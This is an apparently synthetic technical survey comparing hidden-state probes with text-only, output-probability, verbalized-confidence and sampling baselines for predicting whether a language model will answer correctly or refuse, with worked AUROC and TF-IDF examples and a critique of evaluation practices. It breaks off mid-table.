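# Do Hidden-State Probes Beat Simpler Predictors of a Language Model's Behavior? Text-Only, Output-Probability, Self-Report and Sampling Baselines

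## The prediction task and what a baseline tests

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It first processes the prompt, representing each token as a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Each layer in turn updates these vectors, using information from earlier tokens. The prompt-final hidden state is the last prompt token's vector at a given layer. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that uses this vector to predict what the model will do next, such as whether it will answer correctly or whether it will refuse.

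Such forecasts are useful because writing an answer takes far more computation than reading a question. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, let a model skip its written reasoning on 27 text-classification datasets whenever a probe predicted the final answer with high confidence. This cut computation by 65% on average and accuracy by at most 1.4%. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used probes to choose which of several models should get each math problem, and matched the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

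Researchers also treat a good probe score as evidence that the model has some internal sign of what it knows. For both uses, a simpler predictor might have made the same forecast. For example, a question about the mayor of an obscure village looks hard from its text alone. Most of the evidence comes from downloadable, open-weight models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Probes need hidden states, which commercial services rarely release, so the findings may not hold for the largest closed models.

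### From a prompt to a labeled example

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) give a clean example of the procedure in *No Answer Needed*. They put trivia questions to six open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and saved the hidden state at each question's last token, at every second or fourth layer. The model then answered at temperature zero, always taking the most probable next token. The researchers marked each answer correct or wrong against a reference and used that mark as the label for the saved hidden states. They used 10,000 questions to find the best layer, trained the probe on others, and tested it on new questions.

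Running the model takes nearly all the computing time. The team used about 160 hours of GPU time, mostly to collect hidden states, while fitting a probe took under three minutes on an ordinary processor. Fitting also required little data. Training on 160 labeled questions produced a usable probe, and training on 2,560 worked as well as training on the full set of 48,540.

Chat models wrap the user's question in formatting tokens, so the last token of the prompt often belongs to a marker that opens the model's turn, not to the question's final word. Lugoloobi and colleagues tuned the token position along with the layer.

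Correctness is only one possible label. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) sorted a small model's answers to 784 factual questions into 235 correct answers, 147 refusals and 402 wrong answers. Ashok and May also predicted refusals, as well as whether the output would keep to a required format, such as exactly three bullet points.

Refusal and correctness are different kinds of label. A refusal is something the model does, and anyone can recognize it in the output, whereas correctness depends on how the output compares with the world. A mistake in Kazei's answer key could mislabel a right answer as wrong, but it could not make an answer count as a refusal. Refusal may therefore be easier to predict. Consistent with this, Ashok and May found that their probes failed to predict wrong multiple-choice answers, which they attributed to the label depending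 on knowledge the model lacks. However, other probes predict correctness well above chance, so this limit is not absolute.

### The probe and its score

The usual probe is logistic regression. Write $h$ for the saved vector, $w$ for a list of weights of the same length and $b$ for a constant. The predicted probability of the outcome, say a correct answer, is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

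where $w \cdot h$ multiplies each number in $h$ by its weight and adds up the results. Training picks the $w$ and $b$ that give the observed labels the highest probability, minus a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because a hidden state often has more numbers in it than the researcher has examples, and an unrestrained probe could then fit the training labels by accident. Many researchers compress the vectors first for the same reason; Kazei keeps only 16 dimensions out of 2,048. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues skip the fitting altogether. They average the states that preceded correct answers, average those that preceded wrong ones, and take the difference between the two averages as $w$.

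The standard score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe scores five questions, two that the model will answer correctly and three that it will get wrong. The first two score 0.9 and 0.6, and the other three score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a correct case with a wrong one. The 0.9 is higher than all three wrong cases and the 0.6 is higher than two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

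Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, is easier to understand than AUROC but depends on how common each outcome is. Among the 549 refusals and wrong answers in Kazei's data, a rule that always predicts "wrong" has an accuracy of 73.2% but an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) is a small-scale example of comparing a probe with a simple baseline. Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, attempted 444 programming tasks and passed the tests on 40.1% of them on the first try. A probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token predicted which tasks the model would pass with an AUROC of 0.881. A classifier given only the number of tokens in the prompt reached 0.657, so its gain over chance (0.5) was about two fifths of the probe's. Di Cicco then subtracted the linear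 effect of length from every dimension of the hidden states and retrained the probe, which still scored 0.842.

So length explains little of that probe's success. Length is a weak baseline, though, and adding a little more information can change the result. In a test where models had to write conclusions from premises, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compared probes on the pre-answer state with a baseline of four difficulty features, including the number of premises and the prompt's length. When both had to transfer to new data, the four features beat every probe. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, revisited four influential probing studies and computed a text-only baseline for each. Some of the original claims held up, while others turned out to rest largely on information already in the input text.

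### The rival predictors

Four kinds of rival recur in the literature. The table sets them beside the probe.

| Predictor | What it sees | Cost per question | Needs labeled examples? | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Prompt-final hidden state | One pass over the prompt, plus one weighted sum | Yes | Internals |
| Text-only classifier | The prompt text | One run of a separate, often tiny, classifier | Yes: the model's results on earlier prompts | None when predicting |
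| First-token probabilities | The model's distribution over the first token of its answer | One pass over the prompt | No for a single raw score; yes for a classifier trained on many probabilities | Output probabilities |
| Verbalized confidence | The model's own statement of how likely it is to be right | An extra request and a short reply | No | Text output |
| Sampling consistency | Several answers to the same prompt | Several full answers and a comparison of them | No | Text output, in most versions |

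A text-only classifier can be as simple as a word count or as complex as a fine-tuned language model. Its inputs include nothing the target model computes, but it is trained on the target model's record of successes and failures.

The forward pass that a probe requires also produces first-token probabilities. The simplest score is the probability of the top token. A common variant is to ask the model whether a proposed answer is true and use the probability of "Yes", which evaluates an answer that already exists. Verbalized confidence requires only chat access to the model, but *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the stated figure changes with the phrasing of the request.

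Sampling takes the most compute. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses a typical low-compute version, which draws three extra answers with some randomness and counts how many agree with the model's default answer. Not every version works from text alone. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) uses a measure that compares the hidden states of the sampled answers.

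*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) uses an existing classification of detectors by the access they need. Black-box methods use only text, gray-box methods also use token probabilities, and white-box methods read hidden states. For customers of a commercial model, access may determine the choice of method, regardless of how well each one scores. According to *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), many commercial interfaces expose the 20 highest-scoring tokens. That is enough for a gray-box method but not for a probe, which needs hidden states.

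The predictors also differ in timing. Probes, text-only classifiers and first-token probabilities are available before the model writes anything, but measuring sampling consistency requires several generated answers. A comparison that ignores this gives the sampling predictor extra evidence as well as extra compute.

### Where the information comes from

It is tempting to think that a probe wins because the hidden state contains something the prompt does not. It cannot. For a fixed model, the hidden state is a function of the prompt: the same text in gives the same vector out. The first-token distribution is in turn a function of the final layer's state. The model multiplies that vector by a fixed matrix and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Write $X$ for the prompt, $H$ for the final-layer state at its last token, $P$ for the first-token distribution and $Y$ for the outcome.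 A basic theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, holds that computing on data cannot add information about anything else, so

$$I(Y;P) \le I(Y;H) \le I(Y;X)$$

where $I$ is Shannon's mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. When the model answers at temperature zero, the prompt settles the outcome completely, and anyone with the weights could run the model and look. Random sampling makes the outcome partly unpredictable, but it does so for the probe and the text reader alike.

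Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made this argument against probes for grammar in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They asked what probing a sentence's representation establishes if the sentence already contains all the information the representation does.

In principle, there may be no loss of information at either step. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, under standard training assumptions, two different prompts almost surely produce different last-token states. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. The state therefore identifies the prompt. The full first-token distribution preserves nearly as much information. Kazei's smallest model turns a state of 2,048 numbers into scores for about 152,000 tokens, more than enough to preserve the whole state, and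 *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows how to recover the final state from the probabilities, up to a linear transformation. Information is lost when a researcher reduces the distribution to one number. In models that answer yes-or-no questions about images, Fedzechkina and colleagues found that the scores for "yes" and "no" mainly contained information relevant to the answer, and that they could read further details of the image as they added more tokens' scores.

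The first inequality is guaranteed only for the final layer, but probes often work best on a middle layer. A middle-layer state does not alone determine the first-token distribution, because later layers also draw on the earlier tokens.

If the prompt holds all the information, a winning probe must show something else: that the information is easier to get at in the hidden state, because the model has already done the computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this precise. Fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer can use, for example all logistic regressions. The usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, that $X$ gives about $Y$ is

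$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average surprise (negative log-probability of the true outcome) that any predictor in the family achieves when it sees $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest it achieves when it sees nothing. If the family contains every possible function, this is Shannon's quantity again. For a restricted family, computation can create usable information. Their example is an encrypted message, which fully determines the plain text and is worthless to a reader who cannot decrypt it.

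A smaller case shows the same effect. Suppose a model succeeds when exactly one of two yes-or-no features of a question is present, and all four combinations are equally common. Logistic regression on the two features does no better than chance, so the usable information is zero bits. If a third number records whether the two features differ, the same regression can get arbitrarily close to the full one bit. The third number adds no facts, since it is computed from the two features, but it supplies a step that the regression could not perform.

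In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to probes. They replied to Pimentel and colleagues that a representation helps a limited predictor, and that a probe measures how much it helps. The amount of training data also limits a predictor, and *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) builds that limit into the measure.

The size of a probe's lead therefore depends on the baseline. A probe that beats a word-counting classifier may have a smaller lead, or none, over a large language model fine-tuned on the same text or over the same classifier trained on ten times as many examples, even though the hidden states are the same.

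### Better predictor, or window on the model?

Any reader can use a question's topic, format, length or date to help predict the outcome. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, call this question-side information. They distinguish it from information about the particular model, such as whether it has stored the fact that the question asks for. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" has no factual answer whoever is asked, so a probe needs only the question's meaning to flag it as unanswerable. Predicting that one model will miss a plain factual question that a similar model will get right requires information about the model.

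In practice, model-specific information is whatever an outsider cannot readily work out from the question and the model's past results. This is consistent with the information argument. Once the weights are fixed, even the gaps in knowledge specific to this model are a function of the prompt, but an outsider without the weights does not know that function and can only guess at it from past results. A text-only classifier may learn from those results that the model is weak on history. It will have much more difficulty learning that the model knows one minor treaty and not another, unless its training data include the model's results on both.

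Whether the probe is the better predictor and whether it reads something specific to this model are therefore separate questions. The first requires comparing the probe with the strongest available baseline on the same test items. The second requires a baseline that captures the question's content as well as the model does, without using the model itself. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) provides one by training a probe on a different model's hidden states to predict the first model's results.

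A probe can pass the first test and fail the second. It may beat every word-counting classifier only because a seven-billion-parameter model represents questions better than word counts do, in which case another model's states would work equally well. Conversely, a probe may detect some of what its model has stored and still predict less accurately than the first-token probabilities, which the same computation already produces.

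## How text-only classifiers are built and fairly compared with probes

A probe's lead over a text-only classifier means little unless the classifier is good. Researchers have used classifiers that differ in which clues they can extract from the text.

### From prompt length to word counts

The cheapest version uses one number, the length of the prompt. Lugoloobi and colleagues split each prompt at its spaces, count the words and fit a logistic regression to the count. This helps where long prompts describe harder tasks, as programming problems often do, and fails where the outcome depends on the subject. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tried length on XSTest, a set of 450 requests whose harmless items contain the same alarming words as the harmful ones. It separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.508, which is close to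 chance. (The label is the harmfulness of the request, not a model's behavior, but Tsatsos built the classifiers in the usual way.)

Text-only classifiers can also use hand-made features. Kazei uses the question's length in characters and words, whether it names a year and which one, its numbers of capitalized words, digits and commas, and whether it ends in a question mark. These features can flag questions about events after the model's training data ends, because nearly all of those questions in Kazei's set name a year. They miss any clue that their designer did not think of. Kazei's most generous version adds the subject area and a person's judgment of how hard the question should be. That judgment can reflect knowledge that no program would extract from the wording.

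Word counts remove the need to guess which clues matter. The standard form is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which turns each prompt into a list with one number per word in the vocabulary. In the variant that Kazei and Tsatsos use, a word $t$ that occurs $c$ times in a prompt gets the value

$$x_t = (1 + \ln c)\left(1 + \ln\frac{1+N}{1+n_t}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of training prompts and $n_t$ is the number of them that contain the word. Absent words get zero. The software then rescales each list so that its squares sum to one.

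Suppose a training set has two prompts, "Who won the 1968 Oscar?" and "Who won the 2025 Oscar?" Four words occur in both, so each has the value $1 + \ln(3/3) = 1$. Each year occurs in one prompt and has the value $1 + \ln(3/2) \approx 1.41$. After rescaling, the shared words have the value 0.409 and the year 0.575. If the model answered the first question correctly and the second wrongly, logistic regression gives "1968" a positive weight, "2025" a negative weight and the shared words zero weight. The classifier has no weight for "1969", so the year doesn't affect its prediction for a new question about 1969. The hand-made year feature would have placed 1969 next to 1968.

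This method generally handles rare words poorly. Kazei drops any word that appears in only one training question, so it would usually drop the name of an obscure village, which is perhaps the best clue in the question. Preparing the text can also lose information. Lugoloobi and colleagues reduce words to their dictionary forms and discard very common ones, which may include "not", since it is on standard lists of common words.

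Counting single words also ignores their order, so Kazei counts pairs of neighboring words as well. On XSTest, adding pairs raised Tsatsos's score only from 0.679 to 0.680. Sequences of three to five characters reached 0.728, possibly because they link related forms such as "kill" and "killing".

### Embeddings and fine-tuned models

Word counts treat "film" and "movie" as unrelated, but an embedding, a learned vector that represents a piece of text, can place them close together. Every language model starts from a table with one embedding per token. Averaging the entries for a prompt's tokens gives a simple baseline that captures similar meanings but ignores word order. This baseline is not strictly text-only, because the table belongs to the target model, but it doesn't require running any of the model's layers.

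The averaging is essential because the last token in a chat prompt is usually the same formatting marker, which has an identical embedding for every question. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, used the same fact as a control when separating true from false statements. When every statement ended with a period, the last token's embedding gave an AUROC of 0.500. Without the period, the last token was the word that made the statement true or false, and the average AUROC over six models rose to 0.534.

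Sentence-embedding models process the whole prompt and output one vector, which can reflect word order and context. Researchers also use them to measure how much can be predicted from a dataset's questions alone. Their weakness is that two questions on the same topic get similar vectors even if the target model knows the answer to only one. They also do not always beat word counts. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compared ways of identifying which capabilities a request calls for, using 220 requests with misleading wording. Counts of short word sequences and the sentence-embedding model E5 both got about 62% right, while a probe on Llama 3.1 8B got 79%.

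Fine-tuning adjusts the text model itself to predict the target model's results. The text model can be an encoder such as BERT, DeBERTa or ModernBERT, which processes each token using the words on both sides of it, or a generative language model. Researchers often adapt generative models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Both kinds of model can learn combinations of clues, and may detect that a fact is obscure because of their own training on public text, but they have no direct evidence of which obscure facts the target model has stored.

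These larger classifiers need more labels and can fail without them. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compared several on synthetic logic questions. All of them had access to the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, so this was not a test of the prompt-final state. TF-IDF scored 0.641, a fine-tuned DeBERTa 0.770 and a probe 0.758. The largest text model, Qwen2.5-1.5B with LoRA, scored only 0.552. When Kirin labeled each response by its first stated answer instead of its last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523. Only 45 of the 412 test responses were wrong under the original labels, so some of that drop may be noise. One failed fine-tuning run does not prove that the text contains no predictive information.

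Milios and Pal (2026), in *Scout Before You Route*, also found fine-tuning disappointing. They mainly wanted to predict the cost of each answer, which depends on its length, and small, fully fine-tuned language models did worse than linear probes on a frozen Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B was not one of the models whose answers they were predicting, so these probes also count as text-only classifiers by the definition used here.

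### Why beating a weak baseline proves little

Kirin's probe led TF-IDF by 0.118 (95% interval 0.032 to 0.206), but it had no lead over DeBERTa. If TF-IDF had been the only text baseline, it would have been natural to conclude that the hidden states held something the text did not show.

Kirin also closed the gap by combining the model's token probabilities with six features of the question, such as prompt length and the number of steps in the proof. On 1,164 further questions, this combination scored 0.681, against 0.683 for the hidden states. One of the six features was the correct option, which nobody would have for a new question, so the combination is a control and not a practical alternative.

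*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a probe that predicts when a model is sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics problems. The probe beat TF-IDF by 0.11, but it led a classifier fitted to the entropy of the model's output (how spread out the probabilities are) by only 0.033, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.141.

If prompt length alone predicts the behavior as well as a probe does, the probe's score is no evidence that it detects anything beyond length. A probe that beats this baseline rules out length as the whole explanation, but topic, wording or difficulty could still account for its advantage.

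The margin also depends on the test set. On XSTest, Tsatsos's probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20. When Tsatsos trained the same kinds of classifier only on XSTest and tested them on prompts from another benchmark, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. Both methods did worse on the new prompts, and the probes' scores fell more.

### Subtracting a feature from the hidden states

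Instead of setting a feature against the probe, a researcher can remove it from the hidden states and see what the probe can still do. Statisticians call this residualization. Di Cicco applied it to prompt length in the study of code written by Qwen3-4B. Write $h_{ij}$ for dimension $j$ of the hidden state on task $i$, and $L_i$ for the number of tokens in that task's prompt. For each of the 2,560 dimensions, Di Cicco fitted a straight line,

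$$h_{ij} = a_j + b_j L_i + r_{ij}$$

choosing $a_j$ and $b_j$ to make the squared remainders $r_{ij}$ as small as possible. The probe then received only the remainders. The lines came from the training tasks alone, and Di Cicco repeated the whole procedure on 50 random splits.

Removing length lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.881 to 0.842, although length alone predicts the outcomes with an AUROC of 0.657. Other information in the hidden states evidently predicts many of the same outcomes, so the small drop does not measure how much the original probe relied on length.

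A straight-line correction also leaves curved relationships in place. If prompts of 100, 200 and 300 tokens have the values 1, 0 and 1 on some dimension, the best-fitting line is flat at 2/3. The remainders are 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3, which still distinguish the 200-token prompt from the other two. Di Cicco tested whether such curves could matter by predicting the outcome from length with a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network. None scored above 0.657, so length in any form is unlikely to explain a score of 0.842.

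The more serious gap is that Di Cicco's baselines all used length, and none used word frequencies or difficulty ratings. The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with easy, medium and hard problems. Correcting for length doesn't account for hard problems with short descriptions, which an experienced programmer could often recognize as hard from the text. The study therefore leaves open whether the hidden states reveal more than the task's wording does.

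Residualization can also remove too much. If long prompts make this particular model lose track, subtracting the effect of length removes model-specific information along with the shortcut.

### Rules for a fair comparison

Most of these studies use cross-validation. They divide the prompts into several parts, or folds, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each fold has been the test set. Some folds are easier than others, so the probe and the baseline should get the same folds, which lets an item-by-item comparison cancel the difference in difficulty. Anything fitted, including the compression of the hidden states, should be fitted on the training folds alone, and Kazei follows both rules.

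The probe and the text-only classifier should also get the same tuning. Lugoloobi and colleagues choose the penalty on large weights for both the probe and TF-IDF from the same eight values, using the same validation questions. Otherwise, a probe with a tuned penalty would have an unfair advantage over a baseline at its default setting.

Near-duplicate prompts should all go in either the training set or the test set. Kirin traced inflated results in an earlier paper to a random split that put rows made from the same source item in both sets. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), a study of whether models recognize AI-written text, keeps each human text in the same group as all the AI versions made from it. Tsatsos groups similar XSTest prompts in the same way, so "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" are never split between training and test.

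Templated questions create a milder version of the problem. Kazei generated questions from patterns such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in {year}?" and balanced the folds by outcome, but did not keep questions from the same pattern in the same fold. Both the probe and the text-only classifiers could therefore learn how often the model succeeds on a given pattern. This may raise both scores, possibly by different amounts.

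The choice of layer is harder to equalize. A model with 28 layers has 29 hidden states at the last token, counting the input embedding, so a researcher who reports the best layer is choosing from 29 probes. If those probes were independent and had no predictive power, each with an expected score of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.03, the best would score about 0.56 on average. The real effect is smaller because neighboring layers resemble each other, but researchers rarely choose from as many baselines. Kazei compares the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines and warns that this selection bias affects margins within a couple of percentage points of zero.

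*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured how much probe results rise when the layer is chosen by test accuracy instead of on other data. With 12 layers per model, the average result for a task rose by 0.001 to 0.019.

Choosing a probe's settings on validation data is riskier when the dataset is small. Lugoloobi and colleagues chose the layer, token position and penalty on validation questions, then tested the probe once. On the MATH benchmark, with 1,500 validation questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0.891 in validation and 0.846 in the test. On AIME competition problems, with 149 validation questions, it scored 0.867 in validation and 0.679 in the test. The AIME test has only 30 questions, so its score is noisy, but the validation score was clearly not a reliable guide to the test result.

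Nested cross-validation is the most direct remedy. Within each training set, the researcher runs a second cross-validation to choose the layer, then scores that choice once on the outer test fold. Di Cicco did this with the last eight layers of Qwen3-4B. Layer 30 was chosen most often, in 16 of 50 splits, but every layer was chosen at least twice because their scores were close. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies when a model decides to intervene, also chose layers this way. Its probes beat TF-IDF only modestly before the model reasoned and by much more afterward. The same inner loop could choose among text-only classifiers, so that neither the probe nor the classifier is selected using the test data.

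Some studies adjust the statistics or the design instead. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by as many as 49 layers, which lowers it to about 0.001 at the strictest. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) chooses among 1,089 candidate locations inside a model using three prompt templates, then scores on a fourth. *Excess Separability* (2026) avoids the problem by fixing one score in advance. Passing a stricter threshold shows only that some layer beats chance. To measure a margin over a baseline, a researcher still needs a score that the selection has not inflated.

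### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A permutation test estimates how well a probe would score if the hidden states had no real connection to the outcome. The researcher shuffles the labels among the prompts, repeats the entire procedure and records the score, and does this $B$ times. If $k$ of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the estimated p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + B}$$

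Vicidomini's version repeats the search over layers for every shuffle, so it also accounts for layer selection. The data were 45 pairs of true and false statements, and each of the 200 shuffles randomly swapped the labels within pairs. Across shuffles, the best of 29 layers scored 0.588 on average, so a worthless predictor would have looked slightly successful if compared with 0.5. One shuffle in twenty exceeded 0.664. The real score was 0.938, higher than in any shuffle, for a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005.

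Refitting the probe for every shuffle also accounts for the randomness of training, which a bootstrap that only resamples test items does not account for. *Excess Separability* makes the refitting fast by using ridge regression, a linear method whose predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. A thousand shuffles then take seconds on a laptop, whereas logistic regression needs a new fit each time.

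Shuffling the labels can also show that the assumed chance level is wrong. In another of Kirin's experiments, probes ranked several candidate answers, and a random pick would have found a best answer 28% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels found one 33% to 42% of the time, and Kirin could not explain why. Kirin therefore compared each real probe with a version of it trained on shuffled labels.

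In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a related check for grammar probes, which might label each word as a noun or a verb. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "cat" always belongs to the same arbitrary class. A probe can only get these labels right in new sentences by memorizing which label goes with each word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Low selectivity shows that the probe is flexible enough to learn almost any labeling.

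When the task is predicting behavior, random labels have to attach to something that recurs, such as a topic or a template, because most test prompts are new and a classifier can't predict a random label for a prompt it hasn't seen. Tsatsos made 35 such labelings by dividing XSTest's eight groups of prompts into two sets of four in every possible way, but used them for a different purpose, to check whether fine-tuning changes the direction that marks harmful requests more than it changes arbitrary directions.

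Even linear probes can memorize their training data, since a hidden state often has more dimensions than there are training examples. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, argue for simple probes because a very flexible probe's success may reflect its own capacity to learn rather than what the representation contains.

But neither check detects reliance on surface features. Suppose a model correctly answers every question about events before 2024 and fails on every later one, and a probe uses only the year. The probe's AUROC is 1 on the true labels and about 0.5 on both shuffled labels and random labels assigned to topics, so it passes both checks. Shuffling breaks the outcome's link to the year as well as its link to the hidden state. A text-only classifier trained on the true labels would reveal the shortcut, because it could predict just as well from the year in the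 question.

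## Probes against text-only classifiers in predicting correct answers

Some early work compared probes mainly with guessing. In *FACTCHECKMATE*, Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024) predicted wrong answers from the hidden states of open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On balanced data, their classifiers were usually at least 70% accurate, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their only check on the question text used Llama-2-7B's input embeddings, which gave 52.3% accuracy on medical entrance-exam questions, compared with 72.9% for the hidden states. They concluded that question difficulty did not contribute to their results, but one dataset and such a weak text classifier are too little evidence for that claim.

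Four later studies trained better text-only classifiers. Their results are easiest to compare by the share recovered by text, which is the text classifier's score above chance divided by the probe's. If chance is 0.50, the text classifier scores 0.70 and the probe scores 0.80, the share is 0.20/0.30, or 67%. A share above 100% means the text classifier outscored the probe. The share is unstable when the probe barely beats chance. A high share also doesn't mean the two predictors use the same information, since they may succeed on different questions.

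### Math and programming problems

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) predicted whether Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B would solve a math problem when reasoning step by step. The problems came from AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), Cn-K12 (translated Chinese school exercises) and Olympiad (contest problems). For each model and source, they collected 10,000 training and 1,000 test problems, about half of which the model had solved. The probe was a small neural network applied to the last prompt token's hidden state. The text-only classifier was a similar network applied to a BERT embedding of the prompt.

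The probe was more accurate than BERT in all six comparisons, scoring 60.0% to 76.4% against BERT's 53.5% to 69.1%. For Llama on Olympiad problems, the probe scored 76.4% and BERT scored 69.1%. Chance is 50%, so BERT achieved 72% of the probe's improvement over chance using only the text (19.1 of 26.4 points). On Cn-K12, that share was 85% for Llama and 91% for Mistral.

Afzal and colleagues call BERT a strong baseline and attribute its lower scores to its reliance on shallow features of the language. However, they appear to have left BERT's weights fixed, since they describe its 768-number embeddings as input features for the network and state that they did no fine-tuning. The experiment therefore compares fixed BERT features with fixed features from a model many times larger. Fine-tuning BERT might have narrowed the gap.

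The choice of layer also favored the probe. The researchers tested a probe on each layer's hidden state and reported the layer that did best on the test problems, while BERT supplied only one set of features. Accuracy measured on 1,000 problems has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so picking the best layer could account for much of the probe's 1.6-point lead for Mistral on Cn-K12, but probably not for the 7.3-point lead on Olympiad problems.

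The lowest share, 35% for Llama on AQuA, has a different problem. The researchers balanced the data using labels from GPT-4o mini, but human annotators then relabeled Llama's test answers and judged 56.3% of the AQuA answers correct, so always predicting success would have beaten BERT's 53.5%. BERT identified 72% of the successes but only 30% of the failures, about what random guessing biased toward "correct" would achieve. The probe, at 60.0%, was 3.7 points better than always predicting success.

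Lugoloobi and colleagues tested more models and used two text-only classifiers, TF-IDF and a word count. The probe's largest margin over TF-IDF on math was for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with greedy decoding (temperature zero), where the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 and TF-IDF had 0.64. TF-IDF's improvement over chance (0.5) was therefore 41% of the probe's.

That figure averages the scores on three test sets of very different sizes: 5,000 problems from MATH, 1,319 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 30 from the 2025 AIME contest. The model solved only two of the AIME problems, so a third of the average depends on how the probe ranked those two against the other 28. The probe's AIME score of 0.911 means that it ranked the solved problem higher in 51 of the 56 possible pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem.

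On MATH alone, the probe had an AUROC of 0.837 and TF-IDF 0.762, so TF-IDF recovered 78% of the probe's gain over chance. This share stayed between 76% and 82% on MATH across Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, with every decoding method and reasoning level tested. TF-IDF was much less useful on GSM8K, perhaps because its problems are more uniform in style and level. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with greedy decoding, the probe scored 0.762 on GSM8K and TF-IDF 0.581. Problem length predicted correctness better than vocabulary did, with an AUROC of 0.66, or 61% of the probe's gain over chance.

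Length seems to beat the linear probe for one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general model without the math training. The summary results list an average AUROC of 0.73 for length and 0.68 for the probe. This result is doubtful because the model solved none of the AIME 2025 problems with greedy decoding. AUROC is undefined without at least one success, so it is unclear what the average covers. The researchers may also have swapped two length scores. The summary lists 0.61 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.73 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the separate length scores for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B average 0.73. If the two were swapped, length scored 0.61 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, below the probe's 0.68.

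Text-only classifiers did best on programming problems in this study. The task was to predict whether at least one of five attempts at a LiveCodeBench problem would pass the tests. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the probe scored 0.91 and TF-IDF scored 0.86, which is 88% of the probe's margin over 0.5. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, TF-IDF scored slightly higher than the probe, 0.83 to 0.81, although a gap of 0.02 means little on a test set of 341 problems.

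Length scored only 0.64 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. If length had been the only baseline, text would have appeared to recover 34% of the probe's score above chance. Di Cicco's wide margin over length on the same benchmark may also shrink when word counts are the baseline.

### Human difficulty and the model's own success

A probe might do well just by detecting how hard a problem would be for anyone. Lugoloobi and colleagues examined this using problems from the AMC, a school math contest, because each has a difficulty rating estimated from students' results. They trained one set of predictors on these human ratings and another on the model's own success rate, measured over 50 attempts per problem for the Qwen models and five for GPT-OSS-20B. The scores are Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and equal 1 when the order is the same and 0 when there is no relation.

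| Target and predictor | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, TF-IDF | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
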